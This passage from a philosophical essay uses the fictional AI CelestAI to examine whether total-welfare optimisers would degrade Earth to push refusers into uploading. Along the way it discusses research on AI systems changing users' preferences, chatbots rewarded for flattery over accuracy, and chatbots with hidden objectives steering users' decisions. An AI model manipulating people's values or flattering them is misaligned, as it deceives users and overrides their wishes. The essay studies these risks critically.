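| Decay, by later values | 500,000 | 450,000 | 25 | 950,025 |
| Decay, by earlier values | 500,000 | 225 | 25 | 500,250 |

By earlier values, Keep wins by 1,750 points.

This would happen even if the 45 rated an uploaded life higher than 5. Under Keep they are free to upload and they choose to stay. If their choices reflect their values, an uploaded life scores at most 40 for them, the score of a life on a liveable Earth. Even at 40 each, Decay totals 501,825, which is 175 less than Keep. By these values nobody gains from Decay and the five who never upload lose, so Keep is a Pareto improvement on Decay. A total optimiser that used these values would keep Earth liveable without any special rule to protect refusers.

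The result changes if even one of the 45 was mistaken about uploading. Suppose she refused only because she thought it would kill her, and her uploaded life scores 10,000 by her informed values. The total for Decay rises to 510,245, which beats Keep by 8,245. CelestAI would then ruin the planet for 49 other people to get her to upload. It could reach a higher total, 511,960, if it convinced her with evidence and she uploaded while Earth stayed liveable.

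Decay can still win if CelestAI believes that a refuser is mistaken but can't convince them. Suppose it can convince none of the 45 and thinks that each has a probability $q$ of being mistaken in this way. Each mistaken refuser adds 9,995 points to Decay, so the expected total favours Decay when

$$45 \times 9{,}995\,q > 1{,}750,$$

or when $q$ is greater than about 0.4%. Idealised preferences would therefore give refusers little protection from an AI that was even slightly unsure whether they knew what they wanted.

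### Choosing between earlier and later values

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this choice mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In most formal models of AI decisions, the AI acts in a series of steps, each scored by a fixed reward function. In their model, the person's reward function can change over time, and the AI's actions can affect how it changes.

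In one of their examples, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob at first doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one the AI shows him scores −100. Seeing it changes his values, so each later one scores 100. If the AI scores each step by Bob's values at the time, its running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

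The invented scores for Lars follow the same pattern. Three months of his old life would have scored 18. One month as an unhappy pony and two as a happy one score 2 + 9 + 9 = 20, so changing him gives the higher total by the end of the third month. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a simple case in which the person has two possible sets of values and can't go back after changing. If the change allows a higher average score in the long run, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. CelestAI plans for lives of hundreds of millions of years, so one bad month barely affects the total.

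Scoring every step by the person's initial values removes this incentive but causes other problems. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him that way and turn him back if he changed his mind. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI using his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score each step at −10. Using earlier values could also harm a refuser who stays on a liveable Earth, loses his wife and then freely decides he wants to upload. The AI would count his upload as a loss and might discourage it.

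Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring outcomes for a person whose values can change. They find that each one either risks encouraging undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. One of the eight uses a single privileged set of values. Coherent extrapolated volition would do this by acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Using a single set can still go wrong, as it does for Derek, because acting on the chosen values may lead the person away from them.

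Another of the eight allows the AI to influence people only if, by every set of values they could come to have, the result is at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Applied to everyone on Earth, this rules out Decay, because it is worse than a world without CelestAI by the refusers' earlier values. It might also rule out Keep, because some refusers wanted to live among the people who have uploaded. In some of the paper's examples, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

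### AI systems that change their users' preferences

Real AI systems can have a weaker form of CelestAI's incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, usually earn reward for clicks as they happen. This amounts to scoring each step by the user's values at the time, so a system that plans ahead can gain by making users easier to please. Chatbots trained on human ratings have a related incentive. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so flattery can earn a better rating than accuracy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" for cases in which long interaction makes a system's own objectives part of what its users want. It lists this as a risk of personalised AI but reports no experiment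 measuring it.

Experiments have found that AI systems and online platforms influence people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered users toward harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions on which tactics to use. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. It also cites research in which recommender systems narrowed what people consumed without making them more satisfied overall. These results are only indirect evidence about preferences, because people can make a bad decision or change mood without changing what they value.

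In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. The AI was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

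Much of that gap comes from a drop in preference for an AI among people who talked to a human. Judging by the group sizes, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen an AI before the conversation. The share preferring an AI rose by only about two percentage points in the AI group and fell by about 17 points in the human group. But among people who had first wanted a human, those who talked to an AI were more likely to choose an AI next time than those who talked to a human.

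The participants answered straight after the conversation, so the effect might not have lasted. Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Preferences shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. Even then, people's underlying values may not have changed. In the shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, so they may have wanted the same kind of support as before and changed their minds about where to find it.

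Some preferences seem to be more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written, about 22 months earlier, on how an AI should behave, and 488 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. Seeing their old answers may have made people more likely to agree with them. The question was also only about how an AI should behave, and someone can keep the same view on that while becoming more willing to confide in an AI.

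## Leaving Earth to the people who refuse

CelestAI has a galaxy to use, so perhaps it doesn't have to choose between the people who upload and the people who refuse. The refusers could keep a habitable Earth while everyone else had the rest of the universe.

Earth is a small part of what such an AI could use. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* puts Earth's share of the Sun's output at $4.54 \times 10^{-10}$, or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that much of its energy. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, doesn't expect so small a loss to save anybody. He argues by analogy that the businessman Bernard Arnault, who has 170 billion dollars, doesn't give away the same fraction of it, about 77 dollars, just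 because somebody asks.

Yudkowsky also doubts that people could pay for the sunlight through trade. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this doesn't guarantee that a worker's output will cover the cost of keeping the worker alive. When cars replaced horses, owners sent horses to glue factories because the animals' work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

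These arguments concern an AI that doesn't care about people. A total optimiser counts the refusers' satisfaction, so it spares Earth whenever the refusers gain more from keeping it than everyone else loses. CelestAI may be closer to the AI that Yudkowsky fears, because it gives no weight to a life without ponies.

### What the sunlight costs

Suppose that 8 billion people have uploaded and that none of the remaining refusers ever would, which sets aside the incentive to let Earth decay. As before, each uploaded person has 10,000 points, and each refuser gains 35 if the AI spares the sunlight.

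If the uploaded people share the Sun's output equally, Earth's sunlight is as much as 3.6 of them use. If their scores rise in proportion to their resources, giving it up costs

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 10{,}000 \times 4.54 \times 10^{-10} \approx 36{,}300 \text{ points}.$$

Each uploaded person loses less than 0.000005 points, but 8 billion of them together lose about 36,300. Dividing that by 35 points per refuser gives about 1,040, so the AI takes the sunlight if fewer than about 1,040 refusers remain.

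The result is very different if scores rise with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same number of points. Suppose a person with resources $R$ scores $10{,}000 + \ln(R/R_0)$, where $R_0$ is an equal share of the Sun's whole output. A doubling then adds about 0.7 points. Losing a fraction $f$ of the energy lowers each score by $-\ln(1-f)$, which is almost exactly $f$ when $f$ is this small. The cost is

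$$8 \times 10^9 \times 4.54 \times 10^{-10} \approx 3.6 \text{ points},$$

and a single refuser's gain of 35 is nearly ten times as large.

Everyone starts with 10,000 points in both cases, but an extra 1% of energy adds 100 points to a proportional score and about 0.01 to this logarithmic one. A steeper logarithm would fall in between. If all 10,000 points came from logarithmic growth between the roughly 100 watts a human body runs on and an equal share of the Sun's output, about $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts, doubling the energy would add about 205 points, and it would take 31 refusers to justify sparing the sunlight.

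| How scores depend on resources | Cost of sparing Earth's sunlight | Refusers needed |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 36,300 | 1,040 |
| Logarithm, 205 points per doubling | 1,070 | 31 |
| Logarithm, 0.7 points per doubling | 3.6 | 1 |
| No gain beyond what people already have | 0 | 1 |

Having more stars reduces the points lost by sparing Earth only if returns diminish. If scores are proportional to energy, doubling the energy halves Earth's fraction of the supply but doubles everyone's score, so the loss is still 36,300 points. If scores are logarithmic, the loss falls to 1.8 points.

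The proportional figure is based on the AI giving up the sunlight for as long as the uploaded people live. If the refusers have no children, Earth has to stay liveable for only about 80 more years. That is less than a millionth of a hundred-million-year life, so the loss falls to about 0.03 points. The AI could also spare only part of the planet. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would keep every living human body going. A permanent reserve with a thousandth of Earth's sunlight would mean a loss of 36 points, so two refusers would justify it if it gave them everything they wanted from a liveable Earth.

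But the AI might be short of matter rather than energy. CelestAI turns planets into computing matter, and Earth contains about 1/450 of the mass of the Sun's planets. If scores rose in proportion to mass and the AI had only those planets to build with, it would lose nearly 180 billion points by leaving Earth intact, which exceeds what five billion refusers could gain.

Five billion refusers may be a plausible number. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, expects that under any roughly democratic system many people, probably the vast majority, would want to live on Earth in their physical bodies. The threshold of 1,040 matters in a world like Iceman's, where almost everyone has already left.

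### Satiable and unsatiable values

A value is satiable if some amount of resources satisfies it fully or almost fully. Someone who wants a house, a garden and friends nearby has satiable values, but someone who wants to prove as many theorems as possible can always use more resources.

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives reasons to expect either kind of value. Once people have met their basic needs, extra wealth benefits them less and less, and Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But future technology could turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and Bostrom doubts that these benefits must diminish sharply. The example of Gates is evidence about what money can buy today, but it is weak evidence about how much a mind that can always add more memory would gain from extra resources.

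A few insatiable people would be enough to make sparing Earth a large loss again. Suppose that all but one of the 8 billion have as much as they want, and that the last person's score keeps rising by 10,000 for every $5 \times 10^{16}$ watts. An AI that maximises the total would give this person all the spare energy in the solar system. It would have the same reason to take Earth's sunlight, and sparing Earth would again forgo 36,300 points.

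### New minds and the total view

Even if every existing person's values were satiable, the AI could use the sunlight to create new people. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on whose satisfaction it counts. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, so adding a happy person improves it. On the person-affecting view, in Bostrom's simple version, obligations are primarily to people who exist now or will exist. Nobody is worse off for not having been created, so the AI's not creating a happy person is not a loss.

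On the total view, diminishing returns within each life no longer protect the refusers. Suppose the AI divides resources $R$ equally among $n$ minds, each of which gets $r = R/n$ and scores $s(r)$. The total is

$$T = n\,s(r) = R \times \frac{s(r)}{r}.$$

The AI chooses the share $r$ that yields the most points per unit of resources. The best share doesn't depend on $R$, so the largest total is $R$ multiplied by a constant. The AI uses extra resources to create more people rather than to give satisfied people more than they can enjoy, so twice the sunlight yields twice the total.

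Bostrom's estimates show how many people this could be. He assumes that a computer powered by one star could perform $10^{42}$ operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes about $10^{17}$. Such a computer could run $10^{25}$ minds at once. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly $10^{13}$ stars, and he concludes that each century of delay in settling them loses about $10^{38}$ potential lives.

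By the same figures, Earth's sunlight could run about 4.5 quadrillion minds. If each scored a single point, they would add 4.5 quadrillion to the total, while keeping Earth liveable for 8 billion refusers would add only 280 billion. A small reserve wouldn't save the refusers either, because the 100 watts that keep one human body alive could run two or three simulated minds at about 40 watts each, and growing food for that body would take far more power.

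This depends on computers being able to host lives worth living. Bostrom cautiously estimates that an average star could support about 10 billion biological humans, not many more than already live on Earth.

On the person-affecting view, the AI has no reason to create quadrillions of people for their own sake, so the value lost by sparing Earth again depends on what existing people want. But uploaded people may want company, and the friends that CelestAI creates for them count once they exist. If each of the 8 billion has ten such friends, sparing the sunlight loses about 40 points under the gentler logarithm instead of 3.6, and one refuser's 35 points no longer outweigh the loss.

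### Carlsmith's case for boundaries

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion without these numbers in *Being nicer than Clippy*. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips and kills everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith argues that a utilitarian with enough power would also kill everyone, at least in theory. To maximise pleasure, it would turn those atoms into hedonium, an imagined material that produces pleasure as efficiently as physics allows. Aiming at beauty or fun instead doesn't help, because human bodies aren't the most efficient way to produce those either.

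Most people wouldn't act like this, even if they could. Carlsmith recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer built by very slow aliens whose society he wanted to change. Fridman eventually agreed that he wouldn't simply slaughter them to get out. Carlsmith calls this niceness, and thinks its key feature is responding directly to what others want. The aliens' desire not to die is itself a reason not to kill them.

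The total optimiser responds only to what people want. Carlsmith finds some appeal in that view, which philosophers call preference utilitarianism, but thinks it fails in cases involving possible people, paperclip maximisers and especially sadists. He looks instead to the liberal tradition, which lets people with different values live together by giving each person a sphere that others may not invade, such as their body, home and property.

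Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours kindly and spend their own money on paperclips, which they stack in their garages and backyards. A liberal considers this their own business, like stamp collecting or being a Mormon. A strict utilitarian thinks somebody could put the garages to better use. Carlsmith calls a wish about what other people do within their own sphere a "meddling preference". Theories about what makes the whole world good tend to produce such preferences, because the whole world includes each person's own sphere.

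Carlsmith then supposes that the sect grows rich and powerful through honest work and fair trade, until it controls most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a secure and very large backyard, but the distant galaxies become paperclips. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from a world in which the sect kills its neighbours and takes their land, because the galaxies had no previous owner. People may compete with the sect for unclaimed space, but they may not attack it merely because they dislike paperclips.

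If the refusers have a right to Earth, an AI that respects boundaries leaves it to them whether or not there are 1,040 of them. The uploaded people could make better use of the sunlight, but that doesn't entitle them to it, just as having better plans for a neighbour's garden doesn't entitle someone to the garden. But the right alone doesn't keep Earth liveable. A nurse who uploads crosses nobody's boundary by leaving her job, and neither does an AI that declines to replace her. Carlsmith's niceness also includes helping people on their own terms when this takes little effort, so an AI that was nice in this sense would keep the hospital open.

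### Who owns Earth, and what they may do there

Carlsmith admits that an ethics of boundaries needs an account of when something comes to belong to someone. He asks whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether a government could tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor people who prefer staples. The same questions arise for the refusers. Five people on an otherwise empty planet might own all of it, or only their houses and fields. The uploaded people used to live there too, and may not have given up their land. If the refusers own only their houses and fields, an AI could respect their property and still cover the rest of the planet with machinery. If they own all of Earth, someone might reasonably propose taxing them.

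Boundaries can also protect abusers. Parents are not allowed to torture their children in private, and Carlsmith accepts that outsiders may sometimes cross a border to stop atrocities. He expects harder cases once people can create suffering digital minds on a home computer. A sadist's private shard in CelestAI's world would be one such case. On Earth, refusers might deny their children medicine or forbid them to upload. Carlsmith notes that interventions to stop abuse are often meant to prevent another boundary violation, but somebody still has to decide which beings have boundaries and what counts as violating them. He concedes that liberalism is not neutral on these questions.

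A terrible future can come about without anyone breaking a rule. Carlsmith mentions a world in which everyone capable of feeling gradually dies or loses their property through lawful competition, until love, joy and consciousness are gone. He therefore thinks a good future also needs people who care about love and joy and have enough power to preserve them. The refusers could lose Earth lawfully too, by selling it bit by bit.

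Rights may give way when the stakes are high enough. Many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five but would hesitate if the number were a million. Carlsmith notes that this moderate view, on which rights hold up to some threshold, has the same problem as utilitarianism, because the amount of hedonium at stake can exceed any fixed threshold. If the $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ possible lives count, the refusers keep Earth only if their right holds however high the stakes are, or if the unborn have no claim against it.

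One commenter on the essay replies that a utilitarian sum can include people's wish to do as they like in their own homes. It can, but the AI would then weigh that wish against everything else. Under proportional scores, a lone refuser's wish to keep Earth would have to be worth more than 36,300 points to prevail, over three times the score of an entire uploaded life. Another commenter suspects that boundaries may become much harder to defend as technology improves. Refusers could hardly defend Earth against CelestAI, so a boundary would protect them only if the AI chose to respect it.

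### Plans to divide the future

Some recent proposals would give people with different values separate parts of the universe. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay from October 2025, distinguishes "mundane" values, which human-scale resources can satisfy, from "exotic" values, which always benefit from more resources. Earth and nearby space would be used for mundane values, and the distant galaxies for exotic ones. The people closest to Earth would live much as people do now, but without extreme poverty or factory farms. Further out there would be virtual worlds, and beyond those, matter arranged to serve ideals that no human could recognise. The hope is that each group could get 99% of what it wants.

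In the essay's example, the mundane side values the nearby region at 100 points and the distant one at 1, and the exotic side has the opposite scores. Splitting both regions in half gives each side 50.5 points, while giving each side the region it prefers gives it 100. An AI that maximises the total would choose the second division, since 200 is the largest possible sum. But if the exotic side's scores were more than 100 times larger, the sum would be highest if that side controlled both regions, including Earth. A bargain that maximised the product of the two sides' gains would leave Earth to the mundane side however anyone rescaled the scores.

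The essay gives this future a likelihood of only about 5%. It multiplies the chances that resources go to whoever values them most (75%), that both kinds of value have comparable influence (50%), that they still want different things when the division takes place (45%) and that the division lasts (30%). The essay expects no division if one set of values dominates, as it would under a total optimiser that counts possible people. Commenters add that some wishes conflict however much space there is. One person may regard wild nature as a mass of suffering, while another regards a managed planet as torture. The author's own example is the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people want a mosque to remain and others want to replace it with a temple.

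*Stratified Utopia* quotes a similar idea from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), in which people with ordinary ideas of a good life would get the Milky Way and total utilitarians would get every other reachable galaxy. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about 20 billion reachable galaxies, so the utilitarians would give up a smaller fraction of the galaxies than the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. MacAskill suggests that the two groups could agree to this division through trade, even if one were a small minority. But the refusers in Iceman's story have nothing CelestAI needs except their consent to upload, so they would be in the position of Yudkowsky's horses.

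*A Protopian Vision for the Age of Intelligence*, an essay with a fictional history of the future, divides people more directly by whether they merge with machines. Some people enhance their brains until ordinary humans can no longer understand them, and even the kindest of the enhanced come to treat the others as wards. Under an "Exodus Accord", the enhanced leave for space and Earth becomes a home for people who have declined enhancement. Jack Clark praised the essay in his newsletter, *Import AI 427* (1 September 2025), as a positive vision of a world with superintelligence.

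The Accord protects the people who stay, but it also restricts them. They are allowed treatment for Parkinson's disease but not a faster working memory, and nobody may connect their mind permanently to a computer network or think too fast for ordinary conversation. Anyone who wants these enhancements has to leave. A woman who wants both a better memory and to stay near her family can't have both, so the Accord solves the refusers' problem partly by creating a similar one for her.

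### What people who decline would be owed

The fictional Earth guarantees everyone housing, food, energy and healthcare as a right. This support starts before the split, when governments take a stake in the leading AI systems and pay every citizen a share of the proceeds. The justification is that AI grew out of centuries of shared human knowledge and therefore belongs partly to everyone. By this argument, a refuser's share is a return on something she already partly owns, so she doesn't lose it by declining to merge.

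Such support would take very little from the people who had uploaded. Ten kilowatts is roughly what an average American uses today for all purposes. If scores rise in proportion to energy, giving one refuser that much would lower the combined score of the 8 billion uploaded people by about two billionths of a point. A total optimiser that counted only existing people would accept that loss. One that also counted possible people might not, because the same ten kilowatts could run about 260 digital minds.

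*Stratified Utopia* proposes that when people on Earth die, they move to one of the more advanced regions, in a new body or as an upload, unless on reflection they would want death to be final. But it also proposes hiding the existence of those regions from them, so that ordinary life doesn't come to seem trivial. They therefore couldn't accept or refuse in advance, and somebody would have to work out what they would have wanted. CelestAI has to ask people before uploading them, but here a refuser who had avoided uploading all her life might wake up as an upload because an AI had judged that she would approve.

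Any permanent settlement also binds people who had no part in making it. *Viatopia* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that almost nobody has described what should come after superintelligence. But it warns against choosing an ideal society now and aiming for it, because past generations were confident about utopias that look dystopian today. The refusers' grandchildren may not share their view of uploading. Under the Exodus Accord, the grandchildren could leave by ship, but if they then enhanced themselves beyond the limits set for Earth, they couldn't return in that form.

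## The refusers under other rules for weighing welfare

A right to Earth would protect the refusers whatever their scores were. Combining the scores by some rule other than addition could also protect them. Anyone who proposes such a rule has to answer the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that seemingly modest premises about risk lead to adding the scores.

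### Harsanyi's theorem

The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill assumed that people's welfare should be added up. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves finds no argument for this in either. Harsanyi's argument for it starts from prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, like a lottery ticket. Expected utility theory holds that each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the better of two prospects has the higher expected utility. To calculate a prospect's expected utility, multiply each outcome's utility by its probability and add the results.

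Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the premises in terms of what is good for people. How good prospects are for each individual follows expected utility theory, and so does how good they are overall. The remaining premise, ex ante Pareto, concerns unanimity: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. From these premises it follows that the social value of an outcome $x$ is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

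$$V(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x).$$

The proof is easiest to follow with two people, Ada and Ben. Each has a utility scale from 0 (their worst outcome) to 1 (their best). Let $V(a,b)$ be the social value when Ada has utility $a$ and Ben has utility $b$, with $V(0,0)=0$. The proof compares two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ada $a$, Ben $b$ | Ada 0, Ben 0 |
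| Second toss | Ada $a$, Ben 0 | Ada 0, Ben $b$ |

In both tosses, Ada has a half chance of $a$ and Ben has a half chance of $b$. Neither toss is better for either of them, so by ex ante Pareto the tosses are equally good overall. Since social value follows expected utility theory, $\frac12V(a,b) = \frac12V(a,0) + \frac12V(0,b)$, and doubling both sides gives $V(a,b) = V(a,0) + V(0,b)$. Social value is therefore the sum of a part for Ada and a part for Ben. Ada's scale means that $a$ for certain is exactly as good for her as a chance $a$ of her best outcome. If Ben stays at 0, only her interests are at stake, so $V(a,0)$ is $a$ times a constant, which is her weight. Likewise, $V(0,b)$ is $b$ times Ben's weight.

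Someone who dislikes inequality may object to the first step, because the first toss gives either both Ada and Ben their outcome or neither of them, while the second always leaves one of them with nothing. But ex ante Pareto doesn't allow a preference for the first toss on that ground, because it is no better for either of them. Fleurbaey concludes in *Assessing risky social situations* that people who want to build equality into the rule must choose between ex ante Pareto and expected utility theory for society. Relaxing the unanimity premise slightly doesn't help them much, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if society's utility function nearly respects unanimous preferences, it is nearly a weighted sum.

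According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi tacitly assumed in his own proof that anybody's outcome could occur alongside anybody else's, and later authors proved the theorem without this assumption.

The theorem does not fix the weights. A weighted sum would favour Keep if each of the five who never upload counted more than 2,561 times as much as each of the 45 who upload only under Decay. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule out such weights with a principle of impartiality, under which an outcome gets neither better nor worse if people merely swap levels of well-being. Everyone's utility then has the same scale and the same weight.

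Some refusers may not fit the premises. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory, implies that no good is infinitely more valuable than another. A refuser who would not accept a one in a trillion chance of waking up as a pony, whatever he got in return, violates continuity. Defenders of the axiom can answer that nearly everyone accepts tiny risks of death for small conveniences, such as driving to a shop. The post adds that the theorem applies only when the probabilities are objective or agreed. CelestAI and a refuser who thinks uploading is probably fatal disagree about the probabilities.

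### Diamond's coin toss

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise that society should follow expected utility theory. In his example, a government has one indivisible good and two people with an equal claim to it. It can give the good to the first person outright or toss a coin. The two results are equally good, so under expected utility theory the toss is as good as giving the good outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) use the case of a single kidney and two patients who need it equally and have waited equally long.

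A judge took the same view in a harder case. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who had helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said that those on board should have chosen the victims by lot.

Harsanyi was not persuaded. According to Segal's lecture slides, *Randomization and fairness*, Harsanyi answered that a lottery does not make the allocation equal, because one person still ends up with everything and the other with nothing. Another puzzle is that, if a toss is better than an outright gift, it might seem better to toss again after the first person wins, and so on for ever. Epstein and Segal reply that the two claims are no longer equal after a toss, since the loser has had his chance.

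The philosopher John Broome instead proposed counting the unfairness as part of the outcome. "Getting the kidney after a fair draw" and "getting the kidney with no draw" are then different outcomes, so a planner can prefer the draw without violating expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson think there is some truth in this but question whether anyone can redescribe the outcomes to fit Diamond's judgement without contradiction.

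Even if Diamond is right, his objection does little for the refusers. It concerns ties, and Keep and Decay are far from tied. Epstein and Segal work out a rule that gives up expected utility theory for society in order to favour fair lotteries. In its simplest symmetric form, it ranks policies by

$$\mu^2 - K\sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of people's expected utilities, $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $K$ sets how much their spread matters. For 100 people, $K$ can be at most 1/99. With the satisfaction scores as utilities and $K$ at that maximum, Keep gets about 25 million and Decay about 90 million.

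### What the utilities measure

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark accept Harsanyi's mathematics but deny that it supports utilitarianism. A utility in the theorem is a number worked out from how prospects compare, while utilitarians want to add up well-being, and the two could differ. Suppose that utility is the square root of well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their total utility is $2\sqrt5$, or about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, it is about 3.2. The equal outcome then has the higher total utility, although total well-being is 10 in both.

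The objection matters for the scores in the example. If they are utilities in Harsanyi's sense, life on a liveable Earth, which scores 40, is only as good for a person as a gamble with a 0.35% chance of an uploaded life and a 99.65% chance of life on a degraded Earth. Few people would be indifferent between the two, even if they believed everything CelestAI told them about uploading. Either the score of 10,000 for an uploaded life is too high, or the scores measure something other than the utilities in the theorem.

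Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" ever had an exact numerical meaning that he could have failed to capture. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate her view with boxes in a warehouse. It is easy to see which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume until somebody chooses a measure. Attitudes to risk provide one measure of well-being, and on that measure Harsanyi's sum is the utilitarian sum.

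Welfare can also be measured by the time trade-off method, which health economists use and which adds up well-being over the years of a life. It could rate a life of a hundred million years at more than a million ordinary ones. Somebody who would not stake an ordinary life on a one in a million chance of such a long life is using a very different scale. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he did not think their proposal answered the objection.

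Whichever side is right about the word "utilitarian", Harsanyi's theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If an extra unit of well-being adds less utility the more a person already has, people should be cautious about gambling with their well-being, and gains to the badly off matter more. If each unit adds the same utility, it is fine to stake all of one's well-being on an even chance of doubling it, and only total well-being matters. Harsanyi's premises rule out being cautious about one's own prospects while being indifferent to how well-being is distributed.

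### A gamble taken in ignorance

Harsanyi had another argument for adding, based on what a rational and sympathetic person would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone. In the example, a hesitant person who could equally be any of the 100 expects 5,020 points under Keep and 9,500 under Decay. If the scores are utilities, that person prefers Decay.

Fifty of the 100 upload under either policy, so the choice depends on the other fifty. Under Keep, each of them scores 40 for certain. Under Decay, someone who doesn't know which of the fifty they are has a 90% chance of scoring 10,000 and a 10% chance of scoring 5. Many people would take that gamble, even people who would refuse the 0.35% gamble.

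It is less clear that the gamble binds the five who lose, because nobody offered it to them. Passengers who draw lots in a lifeboat each have a real chance of staying aboard, but the five were never going to upload, and some of them always knew it. A man in that position doesn't benefit from learning that he would have accepted Decay if he hadn't known who he was.

Harsanyi's answer to Diamond suggests a reply. He asked why a lottery run by officials should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". By this reasoning, the five had their chance when nature and upbringing gave them characters that lead them to refuse. Epstein and Segal partly agree, since they think a natural lottery can make a second one unnecessary. But a past lottery can do this only if people started with equal chances, and it is hard to say when a firm refuser last had an equal chance of becoming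 someone else.

A real agreement would bind more strongly. In Epstein and Segal's example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money, and a planner wants to maximise the product of their utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and split the money evenly. After the toss, the planner would be tempted to give all the money to the loser, because that would raise the product from 24 (12 × 2) to 30 (10 × 3). Epstein and Segal think the planner should stick to the plan, since the loser has had an equal chance. CelestAI could say something similar to the five if all fifty had knowingly agreed to the gamble, but in the story nobody does.

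It is also doubtful whether the choice should be made in ignorance at all. Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, whom Greaves cites, argue against ex ante Pareto in *Decide as you would with full information!* CelestAI knows in advance that Decay will leave five people on a degraded planet, whatever their names are. If it would choose Keep once it learned their names, not knowing them yet is a poor reason to choose Decay. A total optimiser would choose Decay whether or not it knew the names, so the argument won't change its choice. But the argument does suggest that the hypothetical gamble adds little to the case for Decay, and that the AI still has to justify the loss to the five. The gamble weighs possible gains and losses within one life, while the actual gains and losses fall on different people, and many critics of utilitarianism think that sums ignore this separateness of persons.

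### The verdicts

The table applies several rules to the original scores. If CelestAI instead used the values that the 45 held before Earth decayed, Keep would win even on the total.

| Rule | Keep | Decay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 502,000 | 950,025 | Decay |
| Average | 5,020 | 9,500 | Decay |
| Sum of logarithms (same ranking as the Nash product) | 645 | 883 | Decay |
| Atkinson rule, inequality aversion 2 (equality equivalent) | 80 | 99 | Decay |
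| Atkinson rule, inequality aversion 3 (equality equivalent) | 57 | 22 | Keep |
| Maximin (lowest score) | 40 | 5 | Keep |
| Sufficiency, threshold 30 (people below it) | 0 | 5 | Keep |

An equality equivalent is the score that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal scores.

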